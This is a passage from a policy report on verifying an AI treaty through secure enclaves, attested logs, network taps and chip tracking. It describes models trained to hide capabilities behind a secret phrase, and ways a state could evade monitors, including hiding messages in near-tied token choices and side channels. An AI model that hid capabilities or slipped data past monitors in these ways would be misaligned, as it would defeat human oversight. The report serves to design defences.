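The hashes in the signed result link it to a specific model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for users to confirm that the model answering them is the one that was tested. In this design, the enclave publishes the result in a public log. When the developer later offers the model to users from another enclave, that enclave hashes the weights it has loaded and stops if the hash differs from the one in the log.

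Approving the program is harder when part of it is secret. The code that runs a model reveals the model's architecture, which the developer may want to hide. Trask and colleagues suggest letting the developer black out parts of the code. All such code consists of elementary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that come from public software libraries and reveal nothing on their own. The enclave can check that the blacked-out parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.

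This protects the questions but does not show that the hidden code runs the model faithfully, and permitted arithmetic could make the answers worse. The signed result should therefore also include a hash of the code, so that the developer has to use the same code in the released product.

Reviewing real software takes a lot of work even when nothing is hidden. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, needed ten consultants and 100 person-days to review Private AI Compute, Google's enclave-based AI service. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports that a similar audit of WhatsApp's service found 28 problems, eight of them serious. In one case, the measurement left out some configuration files that could change what the software did. A user's attestation check could have passed even if the system did not protect their messages.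 WhatsApp's owner, Meta, fixed the problems that the auditors describe. A program that only runs a test could be much smaller than these services and therefore easier to review.

### What evaluators have tried

Three trials between 2024 and 2026 came progressively closer to this treaty use. In 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran the first in an H100 enclave on Microsoft's cloud. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes this test, which used no real secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions.

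The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the data and running the model took 1 minute and 11 seconds of this, about 4%. People spent the rest of the time agreeing on the computation and approving it. The evaluator could see the model's full architecture, which did not matter for GPT-2 but would for a secret model.

Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a prototype in 2025 that did more of the work automatically. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1, a public model with 8 billion weights. Their enclaves, on Amazon's cloud, had no GPU, which made the trial slow and expensive:

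| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Score on a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of the ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the extra cost came from not using a GPU, since adding the enclave only about doubled the processor's cost and hardly reduced its speed.

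Schnabl and colleagues compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each to fit it into the enclave, and they attribute part of the lower score to this. If a treaty set a limit of 55% on dangerous knowledge, the compressed copy would pass and the original would fail. An enclave with a GPU can run the original, at least for a model of this size.

The third trial was the first to use real secrets on both sides. Google DeepMind announced it on 27 August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google keeps secret. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards. The prompts came from a reserve that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second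 test with its own private prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes protecting two organisations' real secrets as the central milestone that the 2024 pilot had not reached.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge three limitations. Running Gemini on public software components alone would have taken Google a great deal of engineering, so AVERI accepted a set-up in which it could not inspect all the code. Outsiders could not reproduce the exact build of the enclave's operating system. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

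Google therefore owned the model under test, the data centre and the service that confirmed the test was in order. That may be acceptable for the pilot, which aimed to keep test questions out of Google's training data, because AVERI had little reason to think Google would attack its own cloud to read them. A treaty that used the same arrangement would rely on the state being tested to confirm that its own test was in order.

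The pilot also gave the evaluator more than a pass-or-fail result. AVERI decrypted the model's answers, and its own staff graded them. If a treaty allowed only that result to leave the enclave, a program inside the enclave would have to grade the answers.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has signed a research agreement with OpenMined on testing AI systems while keeping models and benchmarks confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

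### Speed and size

Current GPUs lose little speed in confidential mode. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that confidential mode slowed GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, by 6.7% on eight Nvidia H200 chips. Their company, Tinfoil, sells enclave hosting and so has an interest in a low figure, but Nvidia's own figure for the H100, quoted by Trask and colleagues, is even lower, at under 5%.

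The slowdown rose to 33.4% when the evaluators used a tool that reads the model's internal activity. In confidential mode, the GPU computes at full speed, and encryption slows only its communication with the main processor. Normally the processor records the hundreds of instructions needed to produce a token and has the GPU replay them with a single command. The tool can't work with such recordings, so the processor has to send the instructions one at a time, and encryption slows each one. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that a better tool could avoid some of this slowdown by using recordings for the parts of the model that the evaluator is not examining.

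A developer could train a model to hide what it knows unless it is given a secret phrase. A proof of a test score cannot expose this, but access to the model's internal activity could help evaluators catch it. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a design for such tests inside enclaves, proposes giving evaluators signals from inside the model, but not its weights, so that they can look for suppressed capabilities that ordinary questions cannot reliably detect. The design would also limit how much information could leave the enclave. An enclave can run almost any analysis that both sides approve, whereas a zero-knowledge system needs a new proof method for many kinds of calculation. Whether the analysis would find a well-hidden capability depends on how well researchers can interpret models.

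Model size is a bigger limitation than speed. In mid-2025 Schnabl and colleagues wrote that GPU enclaves could not yet span several chips, but a year later one running GLM-5.1 spanned eight. The largest models need more. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, enough to fill 25 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Google's pilot used a single H100, and Trask and colleagues list clusters of many machines as the next step. The team behind the 2024 pilot warned of a new risk with clusters, that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal information about the model.

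All these trials ran finished models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that companies can also train models in enclaves, but none of these trials attempted that, let alone a training run that would occupy thousands of chips for months. On speed and secrecy alone, then, enclaves come close to meeting the second condition for tests of all but the largest models, but nobody has yet shown that they can meet it for frontier training.

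### Why a treaty is harder than a cloud

Those results assume that the enclave works as its maker says. Cloud customers have good reasons to accept this. According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to cheat a customer. The cloud company also has a reputation to lose, and it keeps its servers in locked cages monitored by cameras to stop its own staff from tampering with them.

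Under a treaty, the inspected state owns the building or has legal power over the company that owns it. The state therefore controls the guards and cameras, even though it is the party the enclave is supposed to keep out. It can handle the machines unobserved for as long as it likes, and may also have influence over the manufacturer.

Researchers published several attacks in 2025 and 2026 that show why this matters:

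- TEE.fail, from October 2025, needs physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that it exposes secret keys from both companies' enclaves and undermines Nvidia's GPU attestation, and that Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside the scope of their products.
- DDRop, from September 2026, needs one brief visit to the machine and control of its system software. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, used $159 of parts to interfere with protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD processors and to forge attestations on Intel's, and told both companies before publishing.
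- Mior, from November 2026, needs control of the hypervisor and the server's start-up software. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), it lets an operator read and change the memory of AMD enclaves and fake their attestations, and AMD has responded with firmware updates, the last of which it planned to send to server makers in December.
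- A flaw in attested TLS, the protocol for encrypted connections to enclaves, affects users whose connection an attacker can redirect. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that users can verify a genuine enclave and still send their data to another machine, and that a standards group is adding formal mathematical checks to its work on the protocol.

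De Meulemeester and colleagues mention data-centre insiders, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways to gain access to a machine. A state under inspection would have all of these. If academics can carry out this attack with $159 of parts, a verifier has to assume that a major power can too, and that it may know of other, unpublished attacks.

Manufacturers respond differently depending on the access an attack requires. AMD designed its enclaves to withstand a dishonest hypervisor and dishonest start-up software, so it treated Mior as a fault to repair. It does not plan to fix weaknesses that require physical access. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a notice about an earlier physical attack, AMD says it will not release a fix because the attack is outside the product's threat model, the list of dangers it is supposed to resist.

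Enclaves' weakness against physical attacks is partly a deliberate trade-off. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a trend towards enclaves with very low overhead, even if they resist physical attacks less well. The enclaves fast enough to be attractive for AI are therefore products whose makers rely on the cloud company to guard the hardware. The survey describes such services as effectively joint products of the chip maker and the cloud operator. Gloria Z adds that companies have little commercial reason to make their enclaves strong enough to withstand a state.

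ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, considers confidential computing a significant extra layer of defence despite its vulnerabilities and lack of security certifications (*Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing*, 2025). An extra layer is valuable in ordinary settings, where a bank, for example, already has a contract with its cloud provider and can sue it, but a treaty verifier might have no other layer of defence.

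The harm from a broken enclave depends on where it is. In the prover's data centre, the prover could read the verifier's secret questions or forge a passing result, but its own weights would be safe because they would never leave the building. In the verifier's data centre, the verifier could copy the weights, which few developers would accept. Today's enclaves therefore address the prover's fear of disclosure reasonably well if the prover keeps the machine, but then the verifier has little reason to believe the result.

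### Guarded sites and purpose-built chips

Baker and colleagues, at RAND, reached a similar view of present chips before most of these attacks became public. They think security features in AI chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any verification method. For now, they see unsolved technical problems and "severe security challenges", such as untrusted suppliers. They warn that states may have to replace insecure AI chips, which would be slow and expensive for a country with millions of them. They expect that states could get around checks that rely on these features until there is substantial progress.

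Beyond fixing individual flaws, they call for open-source chip designs made specifically for security and thoroughly reviewed. These designs would control which software a chip can start, keep its data confidential and resist tampering. Makers of leading AI chips would then have to adopt them. Baker and colleagues also suggest tamper-proof enclosures for servers and small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. The two sides might still distrust the factory that made the chips, and better guards at the test site would not solve that problem.

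A jointly guarded site would address much of the list of problems above. If inspectors from both sides watched the machine from the day it arrived, neither state could get the unobserved physical access that TEE.fail and DDRop require. If both sides installed the hypervisor and start-up software together, neither could use them for an attack like Mior. The verifier could also accept attestations only from the chips at that site, making a key stolen from another machine useless.

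But most of the site's security would then come from the guards. The enclave would be a second line of defence, since the two states could run the secret test on an ordinary computer that they had jointly checked and installed in a sealed room. The prover would also have to bring its weights to a place where the other side has guards. This is more intrusive than a test in the prover's own data centre, though much less so than giving inspectors the model.

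Another option is to run the test on several makes of chip. This makes the result harder to forge, but the main drawback, as Schnabl and colleagues point out, is that secrets are more likely to leak. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a state has secretly broken any given make, and three makes run the same test independently. If the verifier accepts a result only when all three agree, the chance that the state can forge it falls from 10% to 0.1%. But each enclave holds a copy of the weights and the questions, so the chance that at least one enclave can leak them rises from 10% to 27%.

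Gloria Z is more optimistic about the long run. She thinks present enclaves are too vulnerable for a treaty, but that engineers can overcome most of their physical and software weaknesses through years of testing, repair and more open designs. The regular discovery of new attacks is compatible with this view, since researchers find flaws in any complex system they study closely. But it means a treaty could not just approve a chip once, and the parties would need to agree on how quickly to install updates and what to do about results from machines later found to have been vulnerable.

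A guarded room is a realistic place to test a finished model, since even GLM-5.1 needed only eight chips. Training takes far more, and putting all of them under joint guard would mean letting foreign inspectors into a country's main AI data centres, which is what the secrecy objection is about.

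## Attested logs and undeclared computing

Zero-knowledge proofs and enclaves establish facts only about the computations a prover chooses to present. The third condition concerns everything else the prover's computers did. A training run at the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100 chip-hours, and a data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available each month. Its owner could provide valid proofs for 90% of those chip-hours and use the rest to train a forbidden model. An owner with 100,000 chips would need only 1% of its monthly chip-hours.

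According to Baker and colleagues, the verifier must check both that the prover has accounted for the use of every AI data centre it has declared and that it has no others. A cheat will look for the weaker check, so doing one well doesn't make up for doing the other badly. Logs can help a great deal with declared data centres, but states would have to rely on much older methods to find undeclared ones.

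### Making a log hard to change

An attested log can chain hashes the way an enclave does when it starts up. Each time a machine finishes a piece of work, it hashes a description of it together with the previous hash. If the verifier receives each hash as the machine produces it, the prover cannot later change or remove an entry without the verifier noticing.

The chain doesn't show that the machine logged everything it did. Baker and colleagues suggest ways for AI chips to reveal missing entries. For example, a chip could keep a permanent count of the entries it has signed. If the count stood at 10,000 and the prover handed over only 9,998 entries, the prover would have to explain the difference. A chip could also limit its own functions unless it regularly received confirmation that its log had arrived. But both methods depend on the chip's security, and a state that extracted the signing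 key could forge the log. Other designs therefore leave the AI chips as they are and put the recording equipment around them.

### A tap at the boundary

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a detailed design of this kind. MIRI staff also wrote the draft treaty with the 10^24 cap. The design assumes the worst case, in which the prover is a government colluding with all its companies and neither side trusts the other's chips.

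The AI chips sit in sealed groups of perhaps a few hundred. Every cable that connects a group to the outside world passes through a network tap, a device that copies or hashes the passing data. The system works as follows:

1. The tap hashes the traffic in slices, without interpreting it, and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
2. The optical fibre that carries the hashes splits in two, so the prover receives exactly what the verifier receives. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap sent nothing else.
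3. The prover stores the traffic and writes a manifest, which lists what it claims the chips were doing and which hashes belong to which job.
4. After the hashes are fixed, the verifier picks some of them at random.
5. The prover sends the matching data, the model and some technical details to a sealed room inside its own data centre. Three computers there repeat the computation: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts.
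6. The computers compare the results with the recorded traffic and check whether the work followed the rules, for instance whether the model was on an approved list. A short verdict leaves the room only if all three agree.

The sampling works the same way as for zero-knowledge proofs. About 3,000 checks that find no violation give 95% confidence that less than 0.1% of the recorded work breaks the rules, however large the data centre is.

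A prover who cannot produce data that matches a hash fails the check. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, the verifier again has to tell cheating from a technical fault. Cankaya leaves the procedure for such cases to the negotiators.

The Glass Perimeter is a simplified version of this design, named after the optical fibre that is the only link between the two sides' equipment. Its tap hashes each of the model's answers separately, so the verifier can easily ask for a particular one. But the tap would have to recognise where each answer begins and ends, which requires more complicated equipment with more room for hidden flaws. In MIRI's design, the tap stays simple and the computers in the sealed room piece the answers together.

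Baker and colleagues would put taps deeper inside the data centre, between servers or even individual chips, to give the verifier evidence about the computation itself as well as its inputs and outputs. However, these links carry so much data that one tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so the taps would have to keep only random samples. Tapping individual chips would also require changes to the proprietary hardware that connects them.

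Tap placement matters most for training. When a finished model answers questions, a tap at the boundary can record the text going in and out. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates. Cankaya says monitoring this would require either a boundary around the whole cluster or taps on its very fast internal links. The Glass Perimeter proposal suggests newer training methods, in which groups of chips work alone for long periods and exchange results only occasionally, so that a verifier could repeat one group's work. This approach is still speculative. MIRI's design is therefore much closer to monitoring how states use finished models than how they train new ones.

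### Smuggling results past the tap

A tap at the boundary is meant to stop the results of a secret job from getting out, though it does not stop chips from running the job. Sending out a model with 70 billion weights would add 140 gigabytes to the traffic, and a verifier could challenge any part of that traffic.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) examines how a prover might hide the results in ordinary traffic. The prover could send messages through the timing or order of data packets, or through header fields that usually contain arbitrary numbers. The proposed device would overwrite those fields with random numbers that both sides help to generate, and release the packets on a fixed schedule. The prover could also cut some answers short, blame faulty hardware, and use the cut-off points as a code. The paper estimates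 that this would carry only about a kilobit a day for a cluster of 200,000 chips.

The model's answers are a much bigger problem. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and when two are nearly tied, small rounding differences can decide which one it produces. If the verifier tolerates these differences, the prover can encode a message by choosing between the nearly tied tokens. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the total would be 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The 140-gigabyte model would take about eight hours. These figures assume the worst case, in which every chip is fully busy and the prover controls every answer.

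The prover might also bypass the tap by sending data through radio signals, sound or the power lines. MIRI's draft relies on guards, sensors, filters and jamming to prevent this. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep such channels below a few kilobits a second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, sending 140 gigabytes would take about 35 years.

A slow channel is still useful to a cheater when the result is short. A stolen encryption key can be just 32 bytes long, and a secret model could stay inside the data centre and send out brief advice. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device cannot deal with this kind of cheating alone. The verifier would also need evidence of how busy the chips were.

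### Why the arithmetic must repeat exactly

If the repeated computation always matched the original to the last bit, the prover could not blame any difference on rounding, and the 40-megabit channel would close. This is difficult on AI chips because their rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, which depends partly on the batch size, the number of requests a chip handles together. The same question can therefore produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times.

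These differences are mostly not random, according to Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026). In its tests on open models, repeated runs gave identical results, even on different physical chips of the same type, when the software, number format, batch size and division of work between chips were also the same. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added partial results in whatever order they arrived. A prover would have to avoid such software and record the batch size, which adds one whole number for each pass through the model.

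The verifier would not need to own the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding decision of several Nvidia GPUs, and tested it on a complete pass through a model with 4 billion weights. Imitating a chip this way is very slow, and an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that it takes around 10,000 times as much computing. This might be acceptable for small samples. MIRI's draft assumes that a fleet of 200,000 chips answers 17 billion requests a day. Repeating 3,000 of these with 10,000 times the normal computing would take about 0.2% as much computing as the fleet uses to answer them all.

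There are other ways to get repeatable results:

- Developers can use software whose results don't depend on the batch size. An earlier version reduced the number of tokens produced per second by about 20%, although DeepSeek reports very little slowdown for its V4 models.
- They can convert the model to whole numbers, which give the same total in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical results for a language model on two different families of processor. But the converted model may behave slightly differently from the original.
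- The verifier can accept approximate matches. *TAO* (2025) calculates how much rounding error each operation could cause and accepts anything within those bounds, so developers can keep their normal software. This could work well for a customer checking a cloud provider, but under a treaty the tolerance would give the prover room for hidden messages.

These results are for finished models, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also made training repeatable on eight chips, with a modest slowdown. Baker and colleagues note that Google trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure, which suggests exact repetition is possible at large scale on at least one company's chips.

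Exact repetition could also expose secret work. If a prover slipped undeclared requests into a batch, the rounding might change and no longer match the declared batch size. But an extra request would sometimes leave no trace in the rounding. In Cankaya's tests, batch size stopped affecting how the model processed prompts once they were longer than about 4,000 tokens. When the model was generating answers, neighbouring batch sizes such as four and five sometimes gave identical results.

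### Adding up the computing

Repeating a sample of jobs can show that the entries in a log are accurate, but it cannot reveal a job that left no entry. To detect unlogged jobs, the verifier has to compare the amount of computing recorded in the log with the amount that was available.

Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days. Each chip has a theoretical peak of about 10^15 FLOP a second and might achieve perhaps 40% of that, which gives a total of about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. The log accounts for 8 × 10^24, which leaves 2.4 × 10^24 unexplained, more than twice the treaty's cap. But the prover could explain the whole gap by saying that its chips averaged 31% of their peak rather than 40%. The verifier would have trouble disproving this, since Baker and colleagues report that the figure can be anywhere from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming.

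Baker and colleagues propose measuring the chips' power consumption as an independent check. Converting energy into FLOP is difficult because the energy a calculation takes depends on the number format, how often the chip fetches data from memory, its clock speed and its temperature. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, computing speed varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day. For a data centre with 100,000 chips, 1% of a month's computing is enough for a whole run at the treaty's cap.

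The verifier could also compare power use over time with the pattern the declared work should produce. A prover might be able to do the declared work more efficiently while imitating that pattern, and nobody knows yet how easy that would be.

The log can also overstate how much computing the declared work took. A prover could list the same job twice, or pad the submitted code with calculations it never ran. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for duplicates and checking intermediate results, and expect padded code to be the hardest trick to catch. They think external devices will work best where a fairly large margin of error is acceptable. MIRI's draft has only a short placeholder on this kind of accounting and refers to unpublished work by others. This is a serious gap, because without accounting the verifier has checked only the jobs the prover chose to log, plus whatever crossed the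 boundary.

Some proposals would restrict what chips can do instead of measuring it precisely. For example, the verifier could fill a group's memory with random data and then demand randomly chosen pieces of it within a strict time limit. Chips that answered in time would have to be holding the random data, which would leave no space for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for a group's working memory and hours for its drives. The time limit has to be very short because a server reads its own memory in about 100 billionths of a second and can fetch the data from another server in one or two millionths. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has yet shown that a device on the network can reliably distinguish local reads from remote fetches.

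Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest giving groups of chips slow external connections. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links but only enough outside bandwidth to send and receive text. If each chip produced 2,000 tokens a second and each token took up 200 bytes with its packaging, the group would need about 50 megabytes a second. Sending a full set of updates for a model with 70 billion weights over that connection would take about three quarters of an hour, whereas ordinary training exchanges updates every few seconds. The limit would therefore prevent many groups from training a large model together in the usual way, though training methods that exchange updates less often could make it less effective.

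Logs also need to cover work other than AI. The same chips can run weather models and physics simulations, and the verifier would need other checks for these unless the prover moved them to other types of chip. If the treaty exempted military data centres, the account would be incomplete however good the taps were.

### What has been built

Much of the equipment already exists for other purposes. Germany's stock exchange operator uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic, and researchers at Rice University have built a device that removes hidden messages from packet headers at high speed. Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated their device in software. The simulation handled 39 megabits a second, about 1/2,500 of the speed of a typical link at the edge of a data centre. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a hardware demonstration in a few months.

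Amodo is building a pilot with taps and repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot uses DiFR, which allows for rounding differences, so it will not test the exact matching a treaty might need. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification equipment and publishes the results, including failures.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a rival design that would record encrypted traffic and measure how much of each answer a permitted computation could not have predicted. Its prototype is still only planned. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a workshop of about 40 people in Berkeley. Most participants agreed on the general approach of external devices and a sealed cluster, but technical demonstrations were at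 a very early stage.

The goal in MIRI's draft is a system that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and takes weeks or months to install. The pilots will provide the first real evidence of whether these targets are achievable.

### Computers that nobody declared

Even a perfect log covers only the buildings with taps. A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the online forum version of MIRI's draft, objected that the scheme fails if a state can build data centres the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed and said the solutions are "more politics-shaped than they are technology-shaped".

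Cryptography cannot reveal undeclared chips, because a proof covers only data that the prover has committed to. A state could put every declared chip in a Merkle tree and prove that any one of them was on the list, but it could not use the tree to prove that the list was complete. To check that, the verifier needs a second list that the prover did not write.

Production records from chip factories could help a verifier detect undeclared computing. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and a cheat could spread a training run over many small sites. If factories had made 2 million chips and states had declared 1.95 million, the verifier would know that 50,000 were missing. Inspectors would count the chips at each site and install cameras to check that nobody removed any. Baker and colleagues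 propose that the verifier follow random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Chips sold before the treaty would be harder to trace.

A strict cap on training runs may be safer if everyone obeys it, but it is much harder to enforce against hidden computers. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, eighty H100s, or ten ordinary servers, could reach the limit in a year. Baker and colleagues cite estimates that 1.5 to 2 million H100s were shipped in 2024. If eighty out of 2 million were in a secret data centre, a verifier who picked 10,000 serial numbers at random and asked to see those chips would have about a one in three chance of picking at least one of the eighty. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, a cheat would need 8,000 chips for a year, and the same check would pick about forty of them.

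Chips could also report their own location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a nearby server within a millisecond must be within 100 kilometres of it. But if a state extracted the private key the chip uses to sign its replies, it could leave a small computer with the key at the declared site and move the chip elsewhere. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes recognising chips by their physical quirks instead, and reports up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Chips that are switched off or disconnected will not reply, so the verifier would still have to investigate every missing one.

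Satellites can find large data centres by their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but ten servers use about 100 kilowatts, no more than a large supermarket. Even a large facility could be hidden underground, underwater or inside a building that appears to have another purpose. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images, public information and inspections of suspicious sites as supplements to stronger methods. They add that concealment carries risks because it requires more people and sometimes rare skills. For example, few companies have built an underwater data centre.

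People who work on a secret project could also expose it. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues suggest that the treaty could require relevant employees to visit an office controlled by the verifier, where they could privately check the prover's declarations against what they know. Every visit would last the same time so that the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies. Intelligence agencies could recruit sources or intercept messages without the prover's cooperation.

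These methods are available now, but their reliability is uncertain. A government could limit a secret project to a small, loyal and closely watched group, and keeping the group small would be easier if AI systems did more of the engineering. A whistleblower is more likely to expose a programme with hundreds of staff than one with ten servers and a few engineers.

### Secrets that the search exposes

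Taps and sealed rooms are designed to protect model weights, training methods and customers' data. Searching for undeclared computers requires different information, much of which a state may consider strategic.

The number of chips is the hardest fact to keep secret, because the verifier must compare the declared total with the number that factories made and sold. A rival that knows the total can estimate how large a model the state could train and how quickly it could expand production if the agreement collapsed.

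A state could keep some locations private by committing to its chip register and opening only the entries the verifier picked. But each inspection would reveal another site, and repeated sampling would eventually expose most of the large ones. Chips that report their own location might reveal only the general area. Baker and colleagues also suggest visiting data centres during construction to check for hidden rooms, as inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Inspectors would then learn the building's layout, which could help someone plan an attack or a break-in.

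Interviews again put training methods at risk, because an engineer who explains what a group of chips was doing may reveal why the company's models are improving. Baker and colleagues would restrict interviews to a narrow set of agreed questions. That protects trade secrets but makes it easier for staff to prepare false answers.

The sharpest conflict would arise over a suspicious site. Suppose satellite images show new power lines leading to a military base, and an intelligence agency believes the base contains AI chips. The agency may not want to reveal how it knows. The accused state cannot prove from a distance that the chips don't exist, so it would have to let inspectors in or leave the accusation unanswered. The treaty would need to settle how many visits each side could demand and what inspectors could see, much as the United States and the Soviet Union tried to do for underground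 nuclear tests in 1963.

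## Equipment that both sides can trust

The fourth condition is that both sides trust the equipment that enclaves, logs and taps depend on. Guards can stop a state from tampering with a machine after it arrives, but they can't protect against a fault that the manufacturer built in. Trust is hard to achieve between the United States and China because the companies behind the leading enclaves (Intel, AMD and Nvidia) are all American.

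### What an enclave's maker could do

To break an enclave's security, outsiders have to find a flaw in it, as TEE.fail and DDRop did. But the enclave's maker could cheat with the keys and tools it already uses in its business.

The simplest way for a chipmaker to cheat would be to sign a false attestation. A verifier accepts a report if its chain of signatures leads back to the maker's root key. The maker could create a key pair on an ordinary computer and use the root key to certify that the pair belongs to a genuine chip. That computer could then sign a report containing the measurement of the agreed test program and the verifier's fresh random number without running the program, and the report would pass all the verifier's checks. The maker doesn't have to alter any hardware, so inspectors who examine the real chips would find nothing wrong.

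The maker also signs the chip's firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and enforces the enclave's isolation. The chip rejects firmware without this signature, which keeps outsiders from changing it, but the maker could sign an altered version that copies secrets out of the enclave's memory. The attestation would correctly identify the new version, but the verifier couldn't tell what it does because the code is closed. Refusing all updates would also be unsafe, because updates repair flaws. For example, AMD responded to the Mior attack with a series of firmware updates.

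A third possibility is a backdoor in the silicon. An enclave's encryption relies on keys that nobody can guess, so a faulty random number generator could defeat it. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues described how to weaken the generator in an Intel processor by changing the chemical treatment of some transistors, without changing the visible layout. This could reduce the randomness of a key from 128 bits to 32, while the output still passed standard tests. A computer could try all 4.3 billion or so possible values of a 32-bit key within minutes.

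There is no public evidence that Intel, AMD or Nvidia has done any of this, and a company caught doing so would lose customers. But its government could order it to help, or recruit someone inside the company. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the US Senate in written testimony that "the U.S. government sets policy" and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply fully (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He was discussing export rules, but Chinese officials can hardly assume that the company would refuse an American intelligence agency. There is also a well-known precedent in Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to governments around the world and was secretly owned by the CIA and West German intelligence from 1970.

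Cankaya concludes that rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to withstand foreign governments, "let alone their own governments".

### Why the two sides fear different faults

The verifier's main fear is forged evidence. The prover's main fear is that the equipment will steal its secrets or let someone shut down its computers from abroad. Whether the maker is a likely culprit depends on whose company it is and where the chips are:

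| Chip maker | Chips installed in | What the maker could do for its government | Who fears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | United States | Sign false results | China, as verifier |
| American | China | Steal secrets or shut down the chips | China, as prover |
| Chinese | China | Sign false results | United States, as verifier |
| Chinese | United States | Steal secrets or shut down the chips | United States, as prover |

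If both countries used American chips, China would have reason to distrust the maker both when inspecting and when being inspected. The United States would mostly have to worry about physical attacks on the chips in China.

Features that reassure the verifier can also alarm the prover. If a chip regularly signs a message confirming its location, the verifier gains evidence, but the chip's owner may wonder what else the message contains and whether the chip also accepts commands. Nvidia's H20 chip raised roughly these concerns.

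### The H20 case

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US limits on exporting AI chips to China, but the US government blocked its sale in April 2025. In May, Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced the Chip Security Act. Tang (2025) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* that the act would require high-end chips to have "security mechanisms" that detect smuggling. In July, the government lifted the block and published an AI plan that recommended exploring location checks on chips to keep them out of "countries of concern".

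On 31 July, about two weeks after the block ended, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors in the H20. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) reproduces the regulator's statement. The regulator cited the American lawmakers' call for tracking and claimed that unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. It gave no technical evidence that the H20 had either capability. Ten days earlier, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign chips might have deliberate backdoors and had suggested domestic chips for sensitive work.

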